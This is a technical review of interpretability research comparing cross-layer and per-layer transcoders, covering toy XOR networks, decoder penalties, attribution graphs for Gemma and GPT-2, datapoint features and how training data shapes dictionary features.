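$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

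All nine values have separate directions in the residual stream, so superposition doesn't complicate the comparison. Neuron $e$ fires if a is true and b is false, and $f$ fires if a is false and b is true. At most one of them can fire, so $e+f$ is 1 if the first XOR is true and 0 otherwise. The same goes for $g+h$ and the second XOR.

| a, b, c, d | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
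| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, $a-b-1$ and $d-c-1$ both equal 1, so $e$ and $h$ fire. The second layer then computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which means true. Only four of the sixteen possible inputs give this answer.

This is a multi-step computation because the second neuron reads only what the first layer writes, and its own output is in a new direction. If it couldn't read $e$ to $h$, its value before the ReLU would always be −1, so it would never fire.

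### What the transcoders learned

Lange and colleagues recorded the MLP inputs and outputs for all sixteen of the model's inputs and trained a JumpReLU CLT on them until convergence, with 32 features per layer. They also trained a PLT for comparison. They standardised the activations so that errors in both layers counted equally. They tried several sparsity penalties, and the runs they describe in detail had an L0 of 2, counted over both layers.

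Both transcoders reconstructed the network perfectly. The PLT's second-layer encoder put weight only on $e$ to $h$, and its features fired only on the four inputs for which the answer is true. The PLT had therefore recovered the second step, although it could have read $a$ to $d$ instead, since they are still in the residual stream at that point.

The CLT had no active second-layer features. Eight first-layer features performed the whole computation as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote the intermediate and final values directly. The other four each detected a case in which one XOR is false, and cancelled what the first four would otherwise have contributed. One feature fired on each true input, and two or three fired on each false input.

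In an attribution graph for the input in the first row, the answer would come from a second-layer feature that takes $e$ and $h$ as input if the graph used the PLT, and directly from a single first-layer feature that detects the complete input if it used the CLT. Neither graph would have any influence from error nodes, so both would get perfect replacement and completeness scores.

The CLT needs several lookup features because one feature can't detect an XOR. Ameisen and colleagues explain the general constraint when they discuss addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A feature's preactivation is a sum of contributions from its inputs, so for a and b,

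$$z(1,-1) + z(-1,1) = z(1,1) + z(-1,-1).$$

If the feature exceeds its threshold in both cases on the left, it must also do so in at least one case on the right, where the XOR is false. The network avoids this problem with a second layer, and the CLT avoids it by giving each true combination its own feature.

Ameisen and colleagues hoped that requiring a CLT to reconstruct every layer's output, not just the model's final output, would help keep its mechanisms close to the model's. The toy CLT met this requirement perfectly and still left out a step. Tests of the final output are even less likely to reveal a missing step. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), CLTs and PLTs preserved an image model's classifications about equally well when they replaced its MLPs, but this doesn't establish that they took the same steps.

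### What an extra decoder costs

Lange and colleagues argue that the training loss encourages such shortcuts because it penalizes writing to another layer much less than activating another feature. Under TopK, an active feature counts once toward the limit on active features, whether it writes to one layer or thirty. Similarly, a penalty that depends only on L0 doesn't increase when a feature writes to more layers. In the Cross-Layer TopK of Zhuo and colleagues, extra decoders even make a feature more likely to be selected.

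The penalty of Ameisen and colleagues does depend on decoder length, but it joins a feature's decoders into one vector before measuring them. If the feature has $N$ decoders of length $r$, the joined vector has length

$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2 + \dots + r^2} = \sqrt{N}\,r .$$

Separate features for each of the $N$ layers would have a total length of $Nr$. With 16 layers, the single feature counts as $4r$ and the separate features as $16r$.

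The reduction in the penalty is larger for strong features because the tanh levels off. The table compares the penalties for different ways of writing to four layers. The starting strength is the number inside the tanh for a feature with one decoder.

| Starting strength | One decoder | Four decoders, joined length | Four decoders, lengths added | Four separate features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
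| 1 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 3.05 |

At a strength of 1, three extra decoders raise the penalty from 0.76 to 0.96, while three extra features raise it to 3.05. So if an early feature has to be active anyway, and a later step produces its result on the same tokens, the CLT can give the early feature another decoder to produce that result. The later feature then stays inactive, and the step disappears from the graph.

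A shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same function, but the loss penalizes active features, not dictionary size. If the toy problem had $n$ pairs of inputs instead of two, the network would need $2n$ neurons in the first layer and one in the second. A lookup table would need $2^n$ features to replace the second step, but at most one of them would fire on any input. Ten pairs would require 1,024 features, but twenty would require over a million, far more than the 32,768 per layer in the CLTs of Zhuo and colleagues. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible for larger problems, which could force a CLT to learn the intermediate steps.

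The toy result alone is weaker evidence for the incentive than it first appears. A faithful dictionary could have one feature for each of the five neurons. Each neuron fires on four of the sixteen inputs, so an average of 5 × 4/16 = 1.25 features would be active. A shortcut could keep the four first-layer features and replace the fifth with four lookup features that each fire on one input and write only to the second layer. The average would again be 1.25, and the decoder penalty could be the same. If a bias supplies the constant part of the standardised outputs, the loss doesn't favour either dictionary.

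The trained CLT had an L0 of 2, so it was less sparse than both of these. The experiment therefore shows that training can settle on a shortcut even when an equally good faithful solution exists. The claim that training prefers shortcuts depends more on the decoder-cost argument and on indirect evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma that CLTs rely more on early layers than PLTs do.

### Whether an exact shortcut is wrong

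In the online discussion of the work, one reader asked for inputs on which the CLT would give a different answer from the network. Numbers other than +1 and −1 would be easy to try, and they could also test whether the PLT does better. The reader thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

The handmade shortcut described above shows how such a test could turn out. Let a = 1, b = −1, c = 0.5 and d = −0.5. Then $c-d-1 = 0$, so $g$ doesn't fire, and with only $e$ active the network's answer is 0. The lookup feature for (1, −1, 1, −1) reads the sum $a-b+c-d$, which is 4 on its own input and at most 2 on the other fifteen, so any threshold between 2 and 4 works during training. Here the sum is 3. With a threshold of 2.5, the feature fires and writes 0.75, which is wrong. A second-layer feature that reads $e+f+g+h$ gets 1, as it does on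 training inputs with one true XOR, and correctly stays inactive. But with a threshold of 3.5 the lookup feature would also stay inactive, so the shortcut doesn't have to fail on this input.

Lange found the suggestion interesting and agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the model on other data, but he did not think this was enough to make it faithful. Two systems could multiply every pair of numbers correctly even though one uses repeated addition and the other uses long multiplication.

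Another reader suggested that a faithful one-layer CLT might exist for this task, since a single MLP can compute the whole function, and asked whether the difference would then matter. Lange replied that no one-layer account can be faithful to a two-step circuit. In his view, researchers use a CLT to learn how the model solved the task, and perfect reconstruction is not enough for that.

Part of this disagreement is about what the graphs are for. An exact shortcut is enough for a researcher who only wants to predict the answer to ordinary inputs, but researchers also use graphs to predict the effect of changing something inside the model. For example, if they prevent the second neuron from reading $e$ on the input in the first row of the network's table, the neuron computes 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the answer changes from true to false. The CLT's lookup feature reads only a to d, so the CLT graph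 predicts no change. Two accounts that give the same answer on every input can thus predict different results for an experiment, and here the PLT's account is right.

### Proposed remedies

Lange and colleagues consider the most promising remedy to be measuring each layer's decoder separately and adding the lengths. A feature with $N$ equal decoders would then count as $Nr$ instead of $\sqrt{N}\,r$, the same as $N$ separate features. They had not yet trained a CLT this way. Crosscoders that compare two models already use such a sum, which encourages features specific to one model.

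A practitioner who tried the change on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported in the discussion that it barely changed how active features were spread over the layers. They also reported that it widened the range of decoder lengths, which made the coefficient inside the tanh harder to set. This is a single informal report, and the spread of active features is only an indirect sign of missing steps.

The tanh may explain the result. In the table of penalties, adding the lengths almost doubles the penalty on a weak feature with four decoders, from 0.20 to 0.38, but raises the penalty on a strong one only from 0.96 to 1.00. If most active features are strong, the change hardly affects the loss. A stricter version would apply the tanh to each layer's decoder separately and then add the results, so that four decoders incur the same penalty as four features.

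Even the stricter version might not fix the toy model. Each lookup feature in the handmade shortcut writes to only one layer, so its penalty would be no higher than before. Separate norms raise the penalty on features that write to many layers, but they don't reward the CLT for following the network's own steps.

Another proposal is to let each feature write only to nearby layers, for example the next five. In a model with 80 layers, this would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, and training would take much less compute. It would rule out long jumps, but it would also split up features that the model actually builds over more than a few layers. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that shorter jumps would remain possible. The shortcut in the toy model needs to reach only one layer ahead, so any useful window would allow it.

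They also consider penalising large differences in the number of active features between layers, but this could force meaningless features into layers that do little. It could also remove features from layers that need them, such as the middle layers in the Qwen CLTs of Zhuo and colleagues.

The last proposal is to add a training loss that rewards features for following the activations of real neurons in their layer. This targets the intermediate steps more directly. In the toy network, it would favour a second-layer feature that fires with the second neuron. It is less clear what the loss should reward in a language model, where many neurons are polysemantic.

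Zhuo and colleagues later cited the decoder-penalty argument to explain the many active features in their CLTs' early layers. But they didn't train CLTs with separate norms or a limited span, so their results don't show whether these remedies work. Researchers could start with the toy network, which would take little compute. They could retrain its CLT with each remedy, from several seeds, and check whether a second-layer feature becomes active.

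## Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same prompts in language models

Lange and colleagues could check both transcoders against the toy network's known steps. For a language model, researchers can score the two kinds of graph, compare them on the same prompts and test them with interventions, but disagreements between the graphs are much harder to settle.

### How much shorter paths improve the scores

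Ameisen and colleagues argued for CLTs by comparing them, on an 18-layer model, with PLTs and with the model's own neurons. They set neuron activations below a threshold to zero, choosing the threshold so that the remaining neurons were about as interpretable as the features of their smallest dictionaries. CLTs did better than PLTs on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability, and both did much better than the neurons.

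They also measured the average length of the paths from input tokens to the output, weighting each path by its influence. The table gives their examples for a CLT and PLTs with 10 million features each.

| Measure | Prompt | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | An analogy between capital cities | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.61 | 0.37 |
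| Completeness score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.80 | 0.78 |

These are single graphs, but CLTs also had the better average scores over 260 prompts.

The completeness scores are almost equal, so a typical node's inputs are about as well explained in both graphs. The large gap in replacement scores probably comes mostly from path length. If 80% of each node's input is free of errors, a CLT path of 2.3 links keeps about $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ of its influence. At 78%, a PLT path of 3.7 links keeps about $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. Both results are close to the measured replacement scores. With the CLT's path length, the PLTs would get about 0.56. The calculation is rough because the path lengths come from a different prompt and completeness is a weighted average.

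A higher replacement score is therefore poor evidence that the CLT is more faithful. Merging seven copies of a Copenhagen feature and skipping a step that the model performs both shorten the paths and raise the score.

PLTs are likely to have copies of a feature in many layers, because the model has to keep amplifying any feature that later layers use. In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and each layer normalises the stream before reading it. If the norm quadruples while the part that represents Copenhagen stays the same, a later layer reads that part at a quarter of its original strength. Ameisen and colleagues saw this growth in their own model.

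Ameisen and colleagues' disturbance test compares the two types more directly. A CLT that skips steps should do badly in it, because its later features don't respond when an intermediate result changes. On the 18-layer model, the direction of the disturbances matched the original model's about equally well with either type. The PLTs had a smaller error one layer after the disturbance, as we'd expect if the CLT had missed some steps. But over several layers, errors built up slightly faster in the largest PLTs, so neither type was clearly more faithful overall.

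The comparison at equal numbers of features also favours CLTs, because each of their features has more weights. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, so a CLT feature has an average of ten vectors (one encoder and nine decoder), compared with two for a PLT feature. With equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs better on some measures and about the same on others.

On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues gave their per-layer transcoders (PLTs) 131,072 features per layer and their cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) 32,768, so that both had roughly the same number of weights. The CLTs still had better replacement scores at a given L0, and they also did better on Llama 3.2 1B. But Lindsey and colleagues describe the PLTs as "not dramatically worse", and a preference for short paths could account for some of the remaining difference.

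### Which layers the active features come from

If CLTs skip steps in language models, their early layers should contribute more than those of PLTs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this prediction on GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. The results are preliminary, according to the abstract.

For GPT-2, Lange and colleagues trained JumpReLU CLTs and PLTs with matched settings. They used 100 million tokens of web text and 10,000 features per layer, and aimed for about 12 to 15 active features per layer. They trained the PLTs for all layers together, on the sum of the layers' losses, so that the PLTs could shift active features between layers as freely as the CLTs.

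The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in layer 0, the first layer, as in later layers, and it had very few in the last layers. The PLTs had similar numbers across layers. Since the settings were matched, the CLT's architecture is the most likely cause of the imbalance.

The imbalance can arise even when the CLT skips no steps. Suppose that on each token the model writes ten features in layer 0 and amplifies them in every later layer, and that each layer also writes five features of its own, which need no amplification. PLTs would have 15 active features in every layer. A CLT would have 15 in layer 0 but only five in each later layer, a third as many as the PLTs, and would still represent every step correctly. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a feature that persists through ten layers can look identical to a shortcut past them.

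Active features are evidently not concentrated in the first layer of every CLT. Zhuo and colleagues' CLTs for Qwen3-8B have the most active features in the middle layers. Lindsey and colleagues report that in Google DeepMind's training runs, the number of active features generally rose with depth, then fell sharply in the last few layers. Neither result includes matched PLTs for comparison, so features may still be in earlier layers than they would be in PLTs.

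For Gemma-2-2B, Lange and colleagues used public dictionaries and compared attribution graphs. They describe a set of 60 prompts, divided equally between memorised texts, handwritten prompts and random sentences from the internet, although the caption of the resulting figure says 45. For each graph they calculated the share of positive edge weight that comes from features in layers 0 to $n$,

$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{l \le n} \sum_{e \in E_l} w_e}{\sum_{l} \sum_{e \in E_l} w_e},$$

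where $E_l$ is the set of positive edges from features in layer $l$ and $w_e$ is the weight of edge $e$. With the PLTs, this share grew roughly in a straight line with depth. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1.

This result is much more extreme than the one on GPT-2, and part of it could come from the measure. For example, two early features might fire on every token, one sending 50 to a later feature and the other sending −50. Their effects cancel, but the measure counts only the 50. If a middle-layer feature sends 5 to the same target, the early layer's share is 50/55, or 91%, even though the middle layer supplies all of the net input. This can happen here because some of the CLT's early features fire on every token. Repeating the calculation with each layer's net input would show how much cancellation affects the result.

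### The settings of the two Gemma dictionaries

The larger problem with the Gemma comparison is that the two dictionaries differ in more than their architecture. The PLTs come from Google DeepMind's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders*. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski made the CLT. According to Anthropic, they developed the *circuit-tracer* library as research fellows there. The settings below come mainly from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The PLTs' total is calculated by multiplying 26 layers by 16,384 features per layer.

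| Setting | PLTs | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by | Google DeepMind | Hanna and Piotrowski |
| Features per layer | About 16,000 | About 98,000 |
| Features in total | About 426,000 | About 2.5 million |
| L0 | Listed separately for each layer | Not listed |

The CLT's width comes from Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*. The CLT's features have a separate page for each layer, but the layer 8 page, *8-CLT-HP*, has no configuration, so it gives neither an L0 nor a training dataset. Neuronpedia's PLT configurations each give a width and an average L0 for a single layer.

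The CLT is therefore six times as wide, so it has more room for lookup tables and feature splitting. Either could make a circuit look more like memorisation, even if the two transcoders had the same architecture.

L0 could also distort the comparison. In a CLT, all layers train together, and training can move active features between them. Each PLT has its own L0, so the number of active features in a layer depends partly on which PLT Google DeepMind trained or the user selected for that layer. Some of the PLTs' even growth with depth may reflect those choices. This problem affects the Gemma experiment but not the GPT-2 experiment.

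Existing dictionaries allow a fairer comparison. The *circuit-tracer* package page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists a second CLT for Gemma-2-2B with 426,000 features in total, the same number as the PLTs. If this CLT's graphs also depended almost entirely on layers 0 and 1, width could not be the explanation, but differences in L0, training data or training code still could be.

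Ameisen and colleagues have also published pairs of graphs for more than a dozen simple prompts, using CLTs and PLTs they trained at the same total size. Training a new matched pair wouldn't take much compute. They estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma-2-2B on a billion tokens takes about 210 hours on one H100 GPU.

### Two explanations of the MIT licence

Lange and colleagues also examined one prompt in detail. The MIT licence, a short text attached to much software, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma-2-2B has memorised it and predicts " sell" after "and/or" with nearly 100% probability. They wanted to know whether the model also uses its general knowledge of English when it recites a memorised text.

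In the PLT graph, two groups of late features on the token " or" produce the answer. One group promotes any form of the word, such as "sell", "sold" or "selling". It is activated by features that detect "and/or" and others that detect software licences, and it also receives edges directly from tokens specific to the MIT licence. The other group is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Together, the two groups select "sell". In this account, the model relies heavily on general grammar, and a few memorised connections correct the result.

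The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes forms of "sell", and another that fires on the commas in this list of verbs. But both get their input mostly from features in layers 0 and 1, which either identify single tokens or fire on everything. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the present-tense verb group. A researcher with only this graph would probably conclude that the model looks up the next word from the preceding ones.

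The PLT's verb features passed two checks. A language model wrote 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features fired at the expected position in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of those without. When Lange and colleagues steered the features with a factor of −0.7, Gemma predicted " selling" instead of " sell". They then wrote a fictional licence that also contained a list of verbs. The same features were active, and steering them again changed the prediction from the present tense to forms such as "publishing" and "licensing".

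These checks show that the features are not specific to the MIT licence, so Lange and colleagues argue that a CLT should represent them separately instead of merging them into a memorised response. This is reasonable, but the verb features did not activate on nine of the 20 suitable prompts, so they may represent something narrower than lists of present-tense verbs.

The steering experiment shows that the two steered directions control the form of the verb, and that the prediction can still change on a memorised text. It doesn't show that the model computes a general verb feature from the list, which is the part of the PLT graph that the CLT graph contradicts. One of the steered features is in layer 25, the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, so no later MLP can respond to it, and changing it moves the output almost directly along its decoder direction. The other is in layer 22, with only three MLPs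 after it. Steering with a negative factor also pushes the model towards other forms instead of only removing the verb features' contribution.

A better test would be to intervene between the early layers and the late verb features. The PLT graph implies that the verb features depend on intermediate results, while the CLT graph implies that early features can supply the whole effect directly. Researchers could hold the intermediate MLP outputs fixed while changing the verbs in the list, then check whether the MLP outputs in layers 22 and 25 still change along the PLT features' decoder directions. If they didn't, the early features could not be acting directly as the CLT graph implies. If they did, the CLT's shorter route would look more plausible.

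Examining how the CLT reconstructs those two MLP outputs would also help. If its early features write the verb direction there, the CLT has replaced the intermediate step with a shortcut. If the direction is in the error nodes, the CLT failed to learn it. The second possibility deserves attention because Lange mentioned in the online discussion that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, which his group could not explain. He gave no details, but a CLT graph may be especially unreliable on a memorised text like the MIT licence.

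One missing group of features is also weak evidence about architecture. Retraining with a new seed can replace most of a PLT's features, so a second PLT might lack the verb features, and a second CLT might have them. Tracing the prompt with several seeds of each type would show whether the difference is consistent.

Lange and colleagues concede that the CLT could be right in this case. The model may recite the licence from a shallow lookup table, and the intermediate structure may be an artifact of the PLT. They also report that results which seemed robust with PLTs often failed to replicate with CLTs, and that steering with CLTs was harder than they expected. Because the model's true steps are unknown, these findings could count against either type of transcoder.

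Steering may be difficult for the more ordinary reason that it can apply part of a feature's effect twice. Suppose a CLT feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and layer 3's output partly depends on layer 2's in the original model. If a researcher adds both of the feature's decoder directions while the model runs, the change in layer 2 already alters layer 3, so adding the second direction repeats part of that change. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the changed MLP outputs in advance and holding them fixed over a range of layers. The result then depends on the range they choose, which isn't an issue when they change a PLT feature in a single layer.

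### CLT features for a known mechanism in GPT-2

Researchers can judge a CLT more easily when they already understand part of the mechanism. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 has to continue with a two-digit number greater than 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found individual MLP neurons that suppress years below the starting year and promote those above it.

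Goodfire trained a ReLU CLT on 100 million tokens, with 49,152 features in each of GPT-2's 12 layers and an L0 of 79 for the whole model. The researchers traced this one prompt and took the 16 features with the largest edges to each of the ten most likely outputs. They then tried about 100 starting years and calculated how strongly each selected feature promoted every possible answer.

The CLT found relevant features without the laborious experiments that the original study had needed. But many of them behaved differently from the neurons.

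| Feature | Active for | Promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest feature for the answer "18" | Most starting years | Years above 12, especially above 60 |
| Narrow comparison feature | Starting years from 6 to 14 | Years from 10 to about 30 |
| Near-lookup feature | Starting year 11 only | Years around 11 |
| Small-number feature | Starting years below 27 | Small years |
| Parity feature | Odd starting years | Even years |

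The neurons respond to the starting year across its range, so each one carries out part of a real comparison. The strongest CLT feature mostly ignores the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year is 90. The narrow features depend on the starting year, but only for a few values. Features like these can produce sensible answers together because one favours large numbers in general and others handle particular starting years. Goodfire notes that the narrowest features look more like special-case lookups than the neurons do.

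This resembles the lookup account of the MIT licence, but Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the narrow features result from sparsity. Sparsity also affects PLTs, so the CLT's extra decoders may not be the cause. Lindsey and colleagues describe a similar difference in studies of how models add numbers. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, while attribution graphs show separate lookup features for combinations of inputs. Any sparse transcoder might break up a continuous representation in this way.

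The features that Goodfire describes lie well past the first layers. If the CLT's features are numbered layer by layer, which fits the one layer that Goodfire states, all the features in the table are in layers 7 to 9, counting from 0. Goodfire selected features by their direct edges to the output, and such features tend to be late, so this may not conflict with the crowded first layer in Lange and colleagues' CLT for the same model. The CLT graph for the MIT licence also has a feature that promotes forms of "sell", but its inputs come from the first two layers. Goodfire's feature analysis doesn't cover the corresponding inputs.

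The study also used only one starting year to select the features, and the researchers suggest that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. They didn't train PLTs. Dunefsky and colleagues had earlier used PLTs to study the same mechanism in GPT-2, so the known neurons could serve as a reference for both types of transcoder. A proper comparison would require tracing the same starting years with matched dictionaries and the same selection rule.

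### Intermediate steps that both kinds of transcoder find

Both MIT licence graphs end with features that promote forms of "sell", and both include some memorisation. They differ in whether general grammar comes in between. If CLTs always removed such intermediate steps, their graphs for other tasks should also run almost directly from early features to the output.

Ameisen and colleagues found a clear exception when they traced "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a CLT. Some features detect that the two numbers end in 6 and 9. These activate features for sums that end in 5, which contribute to a feature for sums that end in 95. A parallel path estimates the size of the sum. The CLT could have learned a separate feature for every pair of numbers, but two-digit addition has 10,000 pairs, and each is rare in ordinary text. A table for the final digits needs at most 100 entries, and each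 applies to many sums.

Interventions supported these steps. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final digit of either number, the features for the final digit of the sum also became weaker, while the path for its approximate size stayed mostly intact. With the features for the 6 suppressed, the model answered 98 instead of 95, getting the tens digit right but giving the final digit of 9 + 9 rather than 6 + 9.

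PLTs show intermediate steps too, such as the "Texas" features in Lindsey and colleagues' graph of the Dallas prompt for Gemma-2-2B. That graph probably comes from PLTs, since Anthropic says its Gemma graphs use the Gemma Scope transcoders. The addition and Dallas results come from different models and tasks, so they don't show that PLTs and CLTs would agree on either prompt. They do show that a CLT can keep a chain of distinct steps in a large language model, at least where a shortcut would need thousands of rarely used features. The MIT licence is nearly the opposite case, because it is one fixed text that appears very often and a few lookup features can reproduce it.

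## Training data that differs from the traced prompt

Whether a lookup feature is worth having depends on how often its input occurs, which researchers partly control when they choose the transcoder's training text. That text is usually general, and much of it comes from the web, but researchers trace all kinds of prompts, including sums, requests for malware and long written-out reasoning. The transcoder may have no feature for a concept that matters to the prompt but is rare in the training text. Text that recurs in the training set can instead produce a feature for one particular input that the model itself doesn't treat as special.

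### What a rare concept looks like in a graph

Suppose an MLP writes a vector of length 2 for each of four concepts, and a dictionary has room for only three features. A feature for a concept removes a squared error of up to 4 on every token where the concept occurs, so features for frequent concepts reduce the total error most. The table gives invented frequencies per 100,000 tokens.

| Concept | Web text | Chat logs |
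|---|---|---|
| Sports report | 500 | 50 |
| Chemistry | 200 | 80 |
| Mention of harm | 100 | 120 |
| End of a harmful request | 1 | 200 |

Trained on web text, the dictionary learns the first three concepts. Trained on chat logs, it learns the last three.

A researcher now traces a harmful request, and a later feature on the same token reads the "end of a harmful request" direction. With the chat dictionary, the later feature receives a single edge of 2 from the matching feature. The web dictionary has no matching feature, but its "mention of harm" feature points in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. If that feature fires at the strength that minimises the error, 1.2, the later feature receives 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 from it and 1.28 from the error node. The researcher would probably conclude that the model reacts to harmful words, when it reacts to being asked for something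 harmful. If "mention of harm" didn't fire, the whole edge of 2 would come from the error node, and the graph would be less informative but also less misleading.

A wider dictionary would have room for the fourth concept, but very wide dictionaries still have gaps. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Templeton and colleagues, whose largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features. Claude could list every London borough, but only about 60% of them had a corresponding feature in the SAE.

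### A repeated example changes the mechanism

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, studied the opposite problem with a one-layer network that computes the absolute value of each number in its input. It needs two neurons per number, one for positive values and one for negative values:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In the training data, each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data with a tanh penalty learned almost exactly the network's own features. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical. The repeated example was the point $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, and the transcoder learned a feature specifically for it, which adds

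$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, its activation on $p$ is 3 − 2 = 1, so it reconstructs the output exactly. The transcoder kept features for the three individual numbers, but their encoders had turned so that they didn't fire on $p$, much as a general feature does in absorption.

The sparsity penalty favours a datapoint feature because one active feature on $p$ incurs a smaller penalty than three. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the penalty's strength, and found that their product determined whether a datapoint feature formed. Such a feature would be faithful if the network had also memorised $p$, but this network applies the same rule to every input.

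A graph for $p$ would have no error nodes, yet it would get the dependencies wrong. In the network, the first output depends only on the first input. In the transcoder, all three outputs depend on the datapoint feature, which reads all three inputs equally. The Jacobians for these three numbers, with the example values of $\lambda$ and $b$, make the difference explicit:

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

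If a researcher lowers the second input from 1 to 0.5, the network's first output stays at 1. But the graph holds the set of active features fixed and predicts that this output will fall to 0.5.

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss. In this example the penalty is 6, one for each wrong entry. Calculating both matrices in full would be extremely expensive for a language model, so Olah instead multiplies them by random vectors $v$ and uses the fact that, up to a constant,

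$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{TC}}v\|_2^2 .$$

Adding this term removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the three individual numbers remained slightly rotated.

The remedy has two known weaknesses. A transcoder can lower the new penalty with features that have large weights but very negative biases. These features change the Jacobian while barely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be the wrong goal for a model in superposition. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for that feature and nine small ones that a transcoder shouldn't copy. Olah asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results at a lab meeting, and its experiments cover only this toy problem.

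Rare and repeated text need different checks because a concept the transcoder hasn't learned often leaves a visible reconstruction error, while a feature that memorizes a single repeated example can reconstruct it perfectly and leave no error.

### How training text changed the features for refusal

The best-known evidence on training text comes from SAEs. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, one using web text from the Pile and the other using chatbot conversations. Both SAEs had the same settings, including 32,768 features and 400 million training tokens, and both datasets used the model's chat formatting.

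| Training text | Unexplained variance on chat | L0 on chat | Unexplained variance on web text | L0 on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 18.8% | 57 | 25.9% | 71 |
| Web text | 24.6% | 75 | 19.2% | 63 |

On text unlike its training data, each SAE activated more features but left more of the model's activations unexplained. If transcoders behave the same way, a graph for an unusual prompt could have more nodes than normal and larger error nodes. A TopK transcoder can't activate extra features, so an unusual prompt would change only the size of the error and which features activate.

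The difference was much larger for the concept of refusal. Earlier research had found a "refusal direction" in chat models, the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Kissane and colleagues reconstructed this direction from the features of each SAE. It took more than 32 features from the web SAE to reconstruct it better than a single feature from the chat SAE did. The chat SAE's most important feature fired at the end of harmful requests. Of the web SAE's three most important features, one often fired at the end of the assistant's answers and another fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

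The web feature closest to the refusal direction seemed to represent references to harm in general, and it often fired on words such as "bomb". Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for any of the 32,768 features to represent them specifically. They also found that removing the chat feature's direction from every layer prevented refusals better than removing the web feature's direction, and slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself.

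They trained only one SAE per dataset, so some of the difference could come from the random seed. But the pattern held when they repeated the experiment on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. For this concept, the text mattered more than which version of the model processed it, since an SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text.

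### Dictionaries for one domain

If a dictionary trained on general text leaves gaps, a researcher can train one only on the kind of text under study. O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and compared them with Google DeepMind's general Gemma Scope SAEs. The medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance at every L0 tested. They had features for infectious mononucleosis and for the femur in injuries, while the Gemma Scope features active on the same kind of text included one for "often" and one for "a" and "an".

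O'Neill and colleagues also fitted a linear map from the original activation to each SAE's error, which is the part of the activation the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the map predicts the error well, the error probably contains directions that extra features could have learned. The errors of the general SAEs were more predictable than those of the medical ones. In an attribution graph, this would suggest that some of the influence from error nodes comes from concepts the dictionary could have represented.

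Medical knowledge may not explain all of the improvement. Most of the dataset consists of exam questions, and O'Neill and colleagues put every example in the same format, so the SAEs could also have adapted to that format. They also trained their SAEs separately from Gemma Scope, so the training differed in more than the data. It would be fairer to train a general SAE with the same code and number of tokens, and to test both kinds on medical text in another format, such as clinical notes.

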